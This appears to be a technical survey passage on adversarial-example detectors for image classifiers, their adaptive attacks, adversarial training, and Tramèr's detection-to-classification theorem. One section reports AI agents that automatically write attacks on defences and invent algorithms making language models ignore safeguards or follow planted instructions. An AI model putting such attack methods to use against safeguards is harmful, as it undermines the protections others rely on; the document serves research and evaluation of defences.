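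At the usual budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, all four detectors were useless. A false-positive rate of 50% is too high for practical use, but the columns for that rate show how normal the attacked images look to the detectors. If attacked images scored like ordinary ones, half would pass. At 8/255, over 90% of those made with the better attack passed the honeypot and sensitivity inconsistency detectors, so most looked more normal to these detectors than a typical real photograph. For steganalysis, Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push an image's score below its value before the attack, which is consistent with the 54% pass rate.

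Neither attack is always better. Against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. A designer who ran only the orthogonal attack would have reported that the detector stopped 63% of attacks, when it stopped at most 17%.

Bryniarski and colleagues asked others not to blindly apply their attack, Orthogonal-PGD, since it isn't the only way to avoid waste and may not suit a new defence. In tests of RLT by Yun and colleagues, for example, ordinary PGD aimed at the detector's own score beat RLT more often than Orthogonal-PGD did.

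### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

If every detector needs its own attack, testing depends on the few people who write such attacks well, and most defences never get an independent test. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that poor evaluations have often held it back.

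Tramèr and colleagues argued informally in 2020 that no automated tool could ever reliably evaluate every defence, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Results from AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, supported their claim. Croce and Hein had run it on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where hand-written attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

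A tool can also adapt its attack to each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* does this by searching for the best combination of reusable attack parts. On 24 defences, the search did better than AutoAttack. It can only find attacks that its parts allow, so it could fail against a defence that takes a new idea to break.

In principle, a language model that can read a defence's code and write a new attack doesn't have that limit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether such models could break published defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences against adversarial images and kept the 51 implementations they could still run. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

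The model gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within a fixed budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). It can run programs and revise its attack any number of times. An attack counts as a break if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

Asking a model to write an attack in one go never worked, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the task into four stages: get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps. With the task split this way, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defences, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research defences but 75% of the teaching examples. The cost ranged from about $0.50 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

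Most attempts failed early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Showing them a published attack on the same defence didn't help much. The models failed mainly at programming, so the test is weaker evidence of whether they could think of a good attack.

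Every model or combination tested broke BAARD, a 2023 detector, reducing its accuracy from 94.1% to 1.3% or less. None broke the honeypot or the detector by Hu and colleagues, although people had broken both by 2021. The copies of those two defenses used in the tests may not represent the originals fairly. The honeypot classifier was only 37.7% accurate before any attack, compared with 87% in the tests by Bryniarski and colleagues.

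Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues updated *AutoAdvExBench* in July 2025 with results from stronger models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the teaching examples. Combining the successes of several agents raised these figures to 37% and 87%. Even a perfect attacker couldn't reach 100%, because the collection includes adversarially trained classifiers, many of which keep more than half of their accuracy under attack.

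These scores are well over a year old, and the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They shouldn't be read as the limit for late 2026, because the main obstacle was coding ability, which has improved greatly since. Automated attacks on language models' own safeguards have also advanced quickly. In *Claudini* (2026), autonomous AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at getting language models to ignore their safeguards or follow planted instructions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, a system built on Claude that looks for such weaknesses by itself. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that Anvil found more serious weaknesses than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and matched them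 in the other.

Neither system attacked image detectors, which have different weaknesses. But both study a particular defence and design an attack for it, which Tramèr and colleagues thought only a person could do. Their argument still applies to any fixed attack, including AutoAttack and Orthogonal-PGD, but not to an agent that writes a new attack for each defence. A detector's designer can no longer count on the shortage of human experts to keep attackers away.

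## Detectors trained or tested against attackers who know them

If attackers can use their knowledge of a detector to evade it, a natural response is to train the detector on their attacks. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues retrained their detector on images that fooled both it and the classifier. This is adversarial training applied to the detector, with the classifier left unchanged.

### The training objective

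Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, give this objective for their method, RADAR:

min over φ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ L_C(x + δ, y) + L_D(x + δ) ] }

Here φ is the detector's weights, and δ is the change to an image x with true label y. L_C is large when the classifier mislabels the altered image, and L_D is large when the detector accepts it as ordinary. The attacker chooses δ to make the sum large, and the defender then adjusts φ to make it small. The classifier's weights are fixed, so the defender can't change L_C, and that term only steers the attack towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

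A detector could satisfy the objective as stated by flagging every image, which would make it useless. RADAR avoids this by making half of each training batch ordinary images.

In an invented example, a detector measures a single feature, h, and estimates the probability that an image is adversarial as 1/(1 + exp(−(wh + b))), with w = 2 and b = −4. An ordinary image has h = 1 and scores 12%. A standard attack produces an image with h = 3, which scores 88%. An attacker who knows the detector searches for an image that has a low h and that the classifier mislabels, and finds one with h = 1.5, which scores 27%.

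The defender labels that image "adversarial", puts it in a batch with the ordinary one and takes one gradient step. With a learning rate of 1, w rises to 2.49 and b to −3.69. The attacked image now scores 51%, but the ordinary image's score has also gone up, to 23%. At the next step the attacker searches again and may reach h = 1.2. Training can succeed only if the detector finds features that an attacker can't push to ordinary values within the budget.

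The robustness gained from adversarial training also depends on the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the training attack often fails to find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist a better attack.

### One detector for each class

In 2020, Yin and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called asymmetrical adversarial training, with one detector per class. The dog detector learns to give high scores to real dogs and low scores to everything else, including images that an attack has altered to raise their scores. Because the detector has to stop an attacker from passing off a cat as a dog, the attack used in training alters only the non-dog images, which is why the method is called asymmetrical.

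The system can classify images in two ways. The first runs an ordinary classifier and rejects the image if the detector for the predicted class gives too low a score. The second uses only the detectors, picking the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejecting the image if that score is too low. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", and the cat, dog and truck detectors give it scores of 2.1, −1 and −4. With a threshold of 0, the first method rejects the image because the dog detector's score is below the threshold, and the second correctly labels it a cat.

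The designers' attack used an inconsistent loss. With better attacks, Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one configuration and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Those are heavy losses, but several other detectors in the same study fell to about zero, which means they give no protection because the attacker can find an image that passes near practically every original. At 37%, the attacker's search still fails for more than a third of the images, so training has probably changed what an attacker can reach within the budget. But 37% is only an upper bound, and a defender should compare it with what plain adversarial training achieves without rejecting anything. The defence also takes a lot of computation because each class needs its own adversarially trained detector, so ten classes need ten and ImageNet would need 1,000.

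The results for the detectors below all come from their own designers, so they lack this kind of outside check.

### RADAR

Lapid and colleagues used six standard network designs, from VGG-11 to ResNet-50, both as classifiers and as detectors. They first trained the detectors on images made by ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Against PGD, every detector had an AUC of 100%. Against Orthogonal-PGD, which targets the classifier and detector together, the average AUC was 13% on CIFAR-10 and about zero on SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

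They then trained the detectors for another 20 passes through the data, this time on Orthogonal-PGD images. The average AUC rose to 98% or more on all three datasets. At a false-positive rate of 5%, attackers with full access evaded the weakest CIFAR-10 detectors on 4–6% of images and the others on almost none.

If these figures held, RADAR would be far ahead of every other defence. The ResNet-50 classifier was 93.4% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so by Tramèr's calculation the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least about 88% at 16/255. By July 2026, the best classifier on RobustBench had reached 75.28% at half that budget.

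However, the attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. This shouldn't happen, because an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 16/255 can also make smaller changes. At smaller budgets, Orthogonal-PGD evaded some CIFAR-10 or ImageNet detectors up to 17% of the time. The true success rate against a detector at 16/255 must be at least as high as the rate at any smaller budget, so the searches at the full budget missed attacks that exist.

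One likely cause is that the detectors were trained only with the 16/255 budget and so learned to recognise large changes. An attack that uses its whole budget is then easier to catch. The attack's step size of 0.03 was also nearly half the budget, which makes the search coarse. Lapid and colleagues saw the attacker's loss level off after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness, but the loss can also level off because the search has got stuck.

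The range of attacks was narrow too. They trained on Orthogonal-PGD and tested on PGD, Orthogonal-PGD and its close relative, the selective attack. They did not try feature matching or changes measured by ℓ2 distance. The detectors usually kept an AUC of 99% or more when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training, but the attack methods were the same.

Lapid and colleagues say there is no trade-off with clean accuracy, because the classifier doesn't change. But because of the detector's false positives, the system gives no answer for 5% of ordinary images. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each update to the detector's weights requires a 100-step attack through two networks. For this reason, they used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

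### Signature-guided verification

The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in November 2026 also trains on attacks aimed at itself, but it learns to give attacked images their original labels. It starts as a copy of the classifier and is in effect a second, adversarially trained classifier that checks the first one's predictions.

Its training attacks are designed to produce normal-looking activations inside the classifier. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate real members of the class from attacked images with the same label. The typical values of these activations are the class's signature. If an activation has a median of 3 and a usual spread of 0.5, an image with a value of 4.5 is three spreads away and gets a penalty of 2.5. Small deviations get much smaller penalties, such as 0.125 for half a spread. An image's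 distance from the signature is the average of these penalties.

To make a training image u from an original with label y, the attack picks a wrong label r and minimises

L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where f is the classifier, g is the verifier and L is the usual classification loss. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true label. G is small when u is about as close to the signature of r, and as far from those of other classes, as a real member of r. The attack takes seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

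The verifier then takes a gradient step to reduce

L(g(x), y) + 1.5 · L(g(u), y) + 0.5 · D

where D measures how far its probabilities on the clean image x have moved from the classifier's. The first and last terms preserve its behaviour on ordinary images, and the middle one teaches it to resist the attack.

Training on these attacks accounts for nearly all of the protection. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it cut the AUC under PGD from 81.66% to 0.98% and raised the share of successful attacks that got past the verifier from 53.80% to 99.80%. (The full version's average AUC over three runs was a little lower, at 79.10%.)

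The signatures made detection worse. Without them, the average AUC under PGD was 83.24% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it was 85.54% without signatures and 80.50% with them. A plausible reason is that an attack that also has to imitate a signature has less of its budget left for fooling the verifier, so the verifier trains on weaker examples. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, clearly on CIFAR-10 and slightly on SVHN.

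The main tradeoff is the verifier's lower accuracy, which was 85.70% on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.43% for the classifier on the same images. The system keeps the classifier's labels, so users don't see the verifier's mistakes directly, but a verifier that often disagrees with a correct classifier needs a lenient threshold to keep false alarms near 5%. The system takes little compute to run, with one pass through each network and about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

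The verifier's results were almost identical against PGD and two other ℓ∞ attacks. This is limited evidence that the verifier generalizes, because all three attacks finish by following gradients against the classifier and verifier with the same budget. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 evaded the verifier 95.63% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN, but only 37.60% on STL-10.

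The size of the images may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than those in the verifier's training. STL-10 photographs are 96 × 96 pixels, and the same change to every value gives a distance of about 5.2, so the ℓ2 limit is fairly strict for them.

### Layer inconsistency

RLT, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, is built without using any adversarial examples. Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions and measured how much each layer of the classifier amplified the difference. Under standard attacks, 87.5% of image pairs had at least one layer that amplified the difference more than harmless alterations normally do, compared with 3.6% for crops, flips and random noise. The largest jump under attack typically made up 70% of the total amplification,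 so the damage seemed to happen at a few layers.

In use, the detector has no clean copy to compare with, so it reconstructs earlier layers from the last one and looks for errors that are both large and concentrated. The score for this part is

(log K − H) · log(average error)

where K is the number of reconstructed layers and H is the entropy, or evenness, of the errors after a softmax. With three layers and errors of 1, 1 and 1, H equals log 3 and the score is zero. With errors of 1, 1 and 5, almost all the weight falls on the third layer and the score is about 0.78. A second score measures how easily the output changes when the image does. RLT converts each score to a number of standard deviations from the norm for ordinary images, squares both numbers and adds them. This means that it also flags images that score unusually low.

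Yun and colleagues attacked this total directly by running PGD on the classifier's loss minus λ times the RLT score. They replaced the parts that block gradients with smooth approximations. The table compares their results with those of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, all on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of about 5%.

| Detector | Trained on attacks aimed at it | Attacker's goal | Attacks that got through |
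| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | No | One chosen wrong label | 100% |
| Layer inconsistency (RLT) | No | Any wrong label | 77–79% |
| Verifier with signatures | Yes | One chosen wrong label | 57% |
| Verifier without signatures | Yes | One chosen wrong label | 51% |

The classifiers differ. The percentages for RLT are shares of all images the classifier originally labelled correctly, while the others are shares of the attacks that fooled the classifier. It is also easier for an attacker to cause any wrong label than a chosen one, so the verifier's lead over RLT may be smaller than it looks.

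RLT still kept some useful signal. At a false-positive rate of 50%, 25–31% of attacks got through, compared with the 50% expected if attacked images scored just like ordinary ones. One reason may be that fooling the classifier conflicts with lowering the reconstruction score. The gradients for these two goals pointed in partly opposite directions for 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, with a median cosine of −0.76. But removing the conflicting part of a step would still leave about 65% of its length, so the conflict slows an attacker down but doesn't stop them.

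With an adversarially trained classifier, the system apparently withstood the same attack on 93.3–93.6% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly. For comparison, AutoAttack fools the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench on about a fifth of the images that model otherwise labels correctly. If Yun and colleagues' classifier is no more robust than that model, RLT would have to stop about two-thirds of the attacks that fool the classifier, but it stops less than a quarter of them with an ordinary classifier.

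That is possible, because adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the activations. But at λ = 1, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% improved the result by only 0.1 percentage points. If many attacks had fooled the classifier and then been caught near the threshold, a stricter threshold should have caught noticeably more. The attack may instead have concentrated on lowering the RLT score and seldom fooled the classifier. Running AutoAttack on the same classifier and then applying the detector would help settle this.

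RLT is easy to fit because it needs only ordinary images and doesn't change the classifier. However, its threshold depends on the kind of images it receives. Yun and colleagues found that RLT could flag too many ordinary images when lighting, image quality or other conditions changed severely, and that they had to reset the threshold using images from the new source.

### Testing batches of queries

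*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of queries comes from the same source as a set of ordinary images, rather than judging images one at a time. Grosse and colleagues did the same in 2017, but their test mainly compares averages, so *USAD* adds two measures of how the images vary.

The first measure compares how spread out the two batches are in the classifier's feature space. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and a batch's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its images. If the average similarity is 0.7 among ordinary images and 0.4 among the queries, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.6, and the measure is (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09. For the second measure, USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares the results between the batches. USAD combines the two measures and sets its threshold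 so that it flags at most 5% of clean batches.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten PGD images when the attacker ignored it. When an adaptive attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the USAD score, USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20 or more.

But Zhou and colleagues gave their iterative attacks only five steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget. A pixel can then reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack can't correct a bad step and still use the full budget. When they ran an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack for 200 steps, USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50.

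Attackers can also hide their images among those of ordinary users. When only ten images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, USAD flagged 35% of batches, even though the attacker did not try to evade it. An attacker who sends one image per batch would be much harder to notice.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to batches, so even a low rate can leave many images to check. A million ordinary inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, and a 5% rate allows 1,000 false alarms. Checking every image in those batches would mean checking 50,000 images, as many as for a detector that wrongly flags 5% of single images. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary images don't change over time. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the two measures, each used alone, flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of clean batches.

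USAD needs no training and doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. The noisy copies slow it down the most. With the second measure, testing ten queries against 100 reference images took 0.64 seconds. Using half as many copies reduced this to 0.37 seconds, with about the same detection rate.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

Some newer classifiers compare images with text. A model such as CLIP turns an image and a phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar the embeddings are. To classify a photograph, it picks the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

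*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other broad categories. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which describe, for example, how closely the image matches each category, whether related phrases get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image shifts or blurs slightly. A small network trained on ordinary and attacked images then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The vision-language model stays fixed, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the system has to process four versions of every image. This takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple confidence check.

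With one of the models, the AUC against three standard attacks was between 98.0% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. When the attacks also targeted the detector, the AUC fell to between 76.9% and 86.0%. The paper doesn't give the attacker's combined objective, budget or number of steps for this test. It also reports no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so these AUCs can't go in the table above.

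The results for older detectors in the same test suggest that the attack was weak. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 74.1% under PGD on CIFAR-10. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified version of it directly in their work on the verifier, the AUC was 0.55%. The networks were different, but an attacker with full access should have been able to lower the AUC far below 74.1%.

Feature matching would be a more demanding test because all 43 numbers depend only on the embeddings of the image and its three altered copies.

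## How hard detection is in theory

Showing that a detector is weaker than its designers believe usually takes a new attack, and many detectors are never attacked by outside researchers. In 2022, Tramèr offered a quicker check. He showed how to turn a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 and never rejects an input. A claim of robust detection therefore implies a claim of robust classification, and researchers have a much better idea of what is achievable in classification.

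### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let f be a system that either labels an input or rejects it. As defined earlier, f succeeds on an input x with true label y if it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the label y or a rejection. The new classifier g handles an input z in up to three steps:

1. If f accepts z, g copies the label.
2. If f rejects z, g searches the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and uses that input's label.
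3. If f rejects all of those too, g guesses.

The theorem says that if f succeeds on x at distance ε, then g labels every input within ε/2 of x correctly.

To prove this, let z be any input within ε/2 of x. Since f succeeds on x, it gives the label y to every input it accepts within ε of x. If f accepts z, then it labels z as y, and g outputs y. If f rejects z, the search will find an accepted input, because f accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. Any accepted input z′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of z and so, by the triangle inequality, within ε of x. Then f labels z′ as y, and g outputs y.

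g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. On ordinary inputs, g is at least as accurate as f, because it copies every label f gives.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at 3. The detector accepts anything within 0.5 of either point, gives it that point's label, and rejects everything else. With ε = 2, an attacker can move the A point anywhere between −2 and 2, and the B point anywhere between 1 and 5. Neither range overlaps the other class's accepted region, so the detector never gives either point the wrong label.

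The classifier built from this detector should withstand changes of up to 1. Suppose it receives 0.9, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from −0.1 to 1.9. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs up to 0.5, which all have the label A, so the classifier answers A.

The distance has to shrink because of inputs like the one at 1.5. The detector can safely reject it, but no classifier can always label it correctly, because an attacker with a budget of 1.5 could have made it from either class.

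Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result isn't a valid message. The receiver can also try to correct the error by picking the nearest valid message, but this works only if a single bit was flipped. If the sender transmitted 000, the receiver correctly turns 001 back into 000 but turns 011 into 111. In general, a code that can detect up to k errors can correct up to k/2, rounded down. In Tramèr's construction, ordinary images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes to them correspond to noise.

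### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier g robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector runs g on an input z and rejects z if g gives any input within ε/2 of z a different label.

Suppose g gives the correct label y to everything within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x with the label y. If an attacker moves x to some z up to ε away, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so g labels it y. That point is also within ε/2 of z, so if g gives z any other label, the detector finds the disagreement and rejects z.

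On the line, a classifier with its boundary at 1.5 becomes a detector that rejects every input between 0.5 and 2.5. CPR, the defence by Chen and colleagues, does roughly this but uses a short PGD attack instead of a full search.

This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects ordinary inputs close to the boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If the 75.28% figure is accurate, a detector built from this classifier would have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at 16/255. But it would reject about 18% of ordinary images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

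The proof also requires a halfway point m, which exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances when pixels can take any value in their range. Tramèr states the result for any metric, which is too broad. Suppose distance is the number of changed pixels and ε = 1. No other image lies within distance 1/2 of a given image, so every classifier is as robust at ε/2 as it is accurate, and the constructed detector never rejects anything. If changing one pixel fools the classifier, it also fools the detector. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) build on this converse in *Two Heads are Better than One* and explicitly require that intermediate changes exist.

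Turning a detector into a classifier requires only the triangle inequality, not a halfway point, but adversarial patches don't satisfy even the triangle inequality. A patch attack can change the pixels in one small area by any amount, and researchers measure its size by the area. Suppose one attacker adds a small patch in the top left corner of an image and another adds one in the bottom right. Each change is small, but a single patch covering both would have to cover nearly the whole image. A detector that withstands any one small patch may fail against two, so neither proof applies to patch attacks.

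### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two made-up claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255, and the second is that a system with a detector has a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. Experts would have doubted the first claim, since the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second is harder to judge, but by the theorem it implies the first.

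Tramèr then calculated the robust accuracy with detection implied by the results of 14 published detectors, and compared each figure with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a more robust classifier than anyone had built. The table gives nine of the comparisons, including those for detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

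| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues (local intrinsic dimensionality) | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
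| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

If the figure for Miller and colleagues' detector were right, the detector would yield a classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Accepting the figure therefore means accepting that the detector's designers also more than doubled the best robust accuracy in classification, an advance they did not mention.

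The 56% derived earlier for Raghuram and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier managed 10%. Their MNIST result is even less plausible. They reported missing at most 5% of attacks with a budget of 8.9, at a false-positive rate of 20%. That budget is well above the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often replace one real digit with another. To succeed on the second digit, the system has to accept it with its correct label, but that label is wrong when the same image is used as an attack on the first digit. The system can therefore succeed on at most one digit of each such pair, so a miss rate of 5% must reflect a weak attack.

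Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The detector by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, but adaptive attacks had already cut its detection rate to zero.

Most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. Some designers might object, as Ma and colleagues did when they said they hadn't meant their method as a defence. The theorem needs a detector that withstands every change within the budget, so a detector that catches 99% of the images from one fixed attack doesn't imply a robust classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reported detection rates were false, but it is a strong reason not to treat them as measures of robustness. The figure of 12 out of 14 also isn't an estimate for detectors in general, because Tramèr picked papers partly for reporting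 enough numbers to derive a bound.

### The same check with newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since then. Besides the 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RobustBench records that Bunzel lists for July 2026 include 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. These budgets don't match the ones in the table, but a classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, which is enough to settle four cases:

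- Lee and colleagues' result implies 81% at 10/255, and therefore at least 81% at 8/255, where the record is 75.28%.
- Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's implies 80% at 13/255, which also beats that record.
- Yin and colleagues' implies 90% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.85, while the record at the easier distance of 0.5 is 87.28%.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, compared with a record of 62.12% at 4/255.

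We can't judge the cases of Miller and Raghuram from the records, because RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking only covers a distance of 0.5. Feinman and colleagues' figure was only seven points above the best classifier of its time, so newer classifiers may well have passed it.

The results claimed for a 2019 detector by Ma and Liu implied a classifier with 68% accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of up to 1/255, when the best classifier reached 55%. The current record holder labels 78.80% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 62.12% under perturbations of up to 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 lies between those two figures and may well be above 68%. The 2019 claim is therefore probably less surprising now, but that isn't evidence that the detector works.

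The check also helps in judging recent detectors. By the theorem, the 88% at 16/255 derived earlier for RADAR would imply a classifier with 88% at 8/255, almost 13 points above the record. This is one more reason to think that its designers' attacks were too weak. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, with roughly 30–40% at 8/255, gives no such cause for doubt, because it implies a classifier with 30–40% at 4/255, and classifiers already did much better than that in 2021.

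### Is the obstacle data or computation?

The classifier in the theorem is impractical because it has to find a nearby accepted input whenever the detector rejects the original. For a deep network, this means searching thousands of dimensions with no guarantee that following gradients will find one. Someone defending a suspicious detector could therefore argue that it implies only a very slow classifier, and that nobody knows how good such classifiers can be.

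Tramèr concedes that it is an open question whether more computation would make classifiers more robust, but thinks that computation is probably not what limits them. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, learning a robust classifier takes more training data than learning an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. Results on CIFAR-10 seem consistent with this. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the resulting networks fail on new images, which suggests a shortage of data. The classifier built from a detector uses no more data than the detector did and does its extra computation only when labelling inputs, so it would be surprising if it were far more robust than any that adversarial training has produced.

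*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) provides some evidence on the other side. It compares how hard it is to attack a network with how hard it is to make one robust, for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero. An attacker must determine whether some allowed change to the input alters the label. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but a proposed change is easy to check by running the network once. A defender must determine whether some setting of the weights makes every allowed change harmless, and even checking one proposed setting means ruling out every attack. Marro and Lombardi proved that the defender's problem belongs to a class that most theorists believe is strictly harder, even when the network only has to be robust around a single input.

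This result suggests that training could fail to find robust weights even when they exist, which would make computation an obstacle after all. But it concerns the worst case, and the proof uses networks designed to encode logic puzzles. The perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images suggests that ordinary image classification isn't such a case.

Marro and Lombardi also showed that checking inputs while the system is in use avoids the problem. Their method, Counter-Attack, attacks each incoming input to see whether a change within ε alters its label, much like the detector in Tramèr's converse. If the attack it uses is perfect, no change of up to ε can beat the defence, and finding a larger change that works is harder than running the defence. Perfect attacks are too slow for large networks, but imperfect ones can come close. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best result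 from seven standard attacks overestimated the true distance to the decision boundary by only 2–5% on average. Because the check identifies inputs near the boundary without improving the boundary itself, a detector built on a classifier with poor robust accuracy still rejects too many inputs.

Cryptographers have built tasks for which learning a robust classifier is possible in principle but computationally infeasible. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for these tasks, because it would only convert the detector into an inefficient classifier, which is already known to exist. Tramèr doubts that classifying natural images is such a task. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be able to do it.

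Limits that apply to every classifier, however slow, do carry over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. Tramèr's theorem then implies that any detector for these tasks with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2, which doesn't follow from the theorem.) In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) reached a similar conclusion directly for two-class problems. They showed that greater robustness means worse performance on ordinary inputs, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject.

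### Certified detectors

Certified results are a cleaner test of how detection and classification compare than empirical ones, because a better attack can't overturn them. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra "reject" class and proved that it had 37% robust accuracy with detection at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

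The theorem doesn't require such a close match. With unlimited time, a robust classifier can be certified by checking every possible change, so extra computation would clearly help here. Still, the figures suggest that with the methods of the time, rejection extended robustness to about twice the distance and little further.

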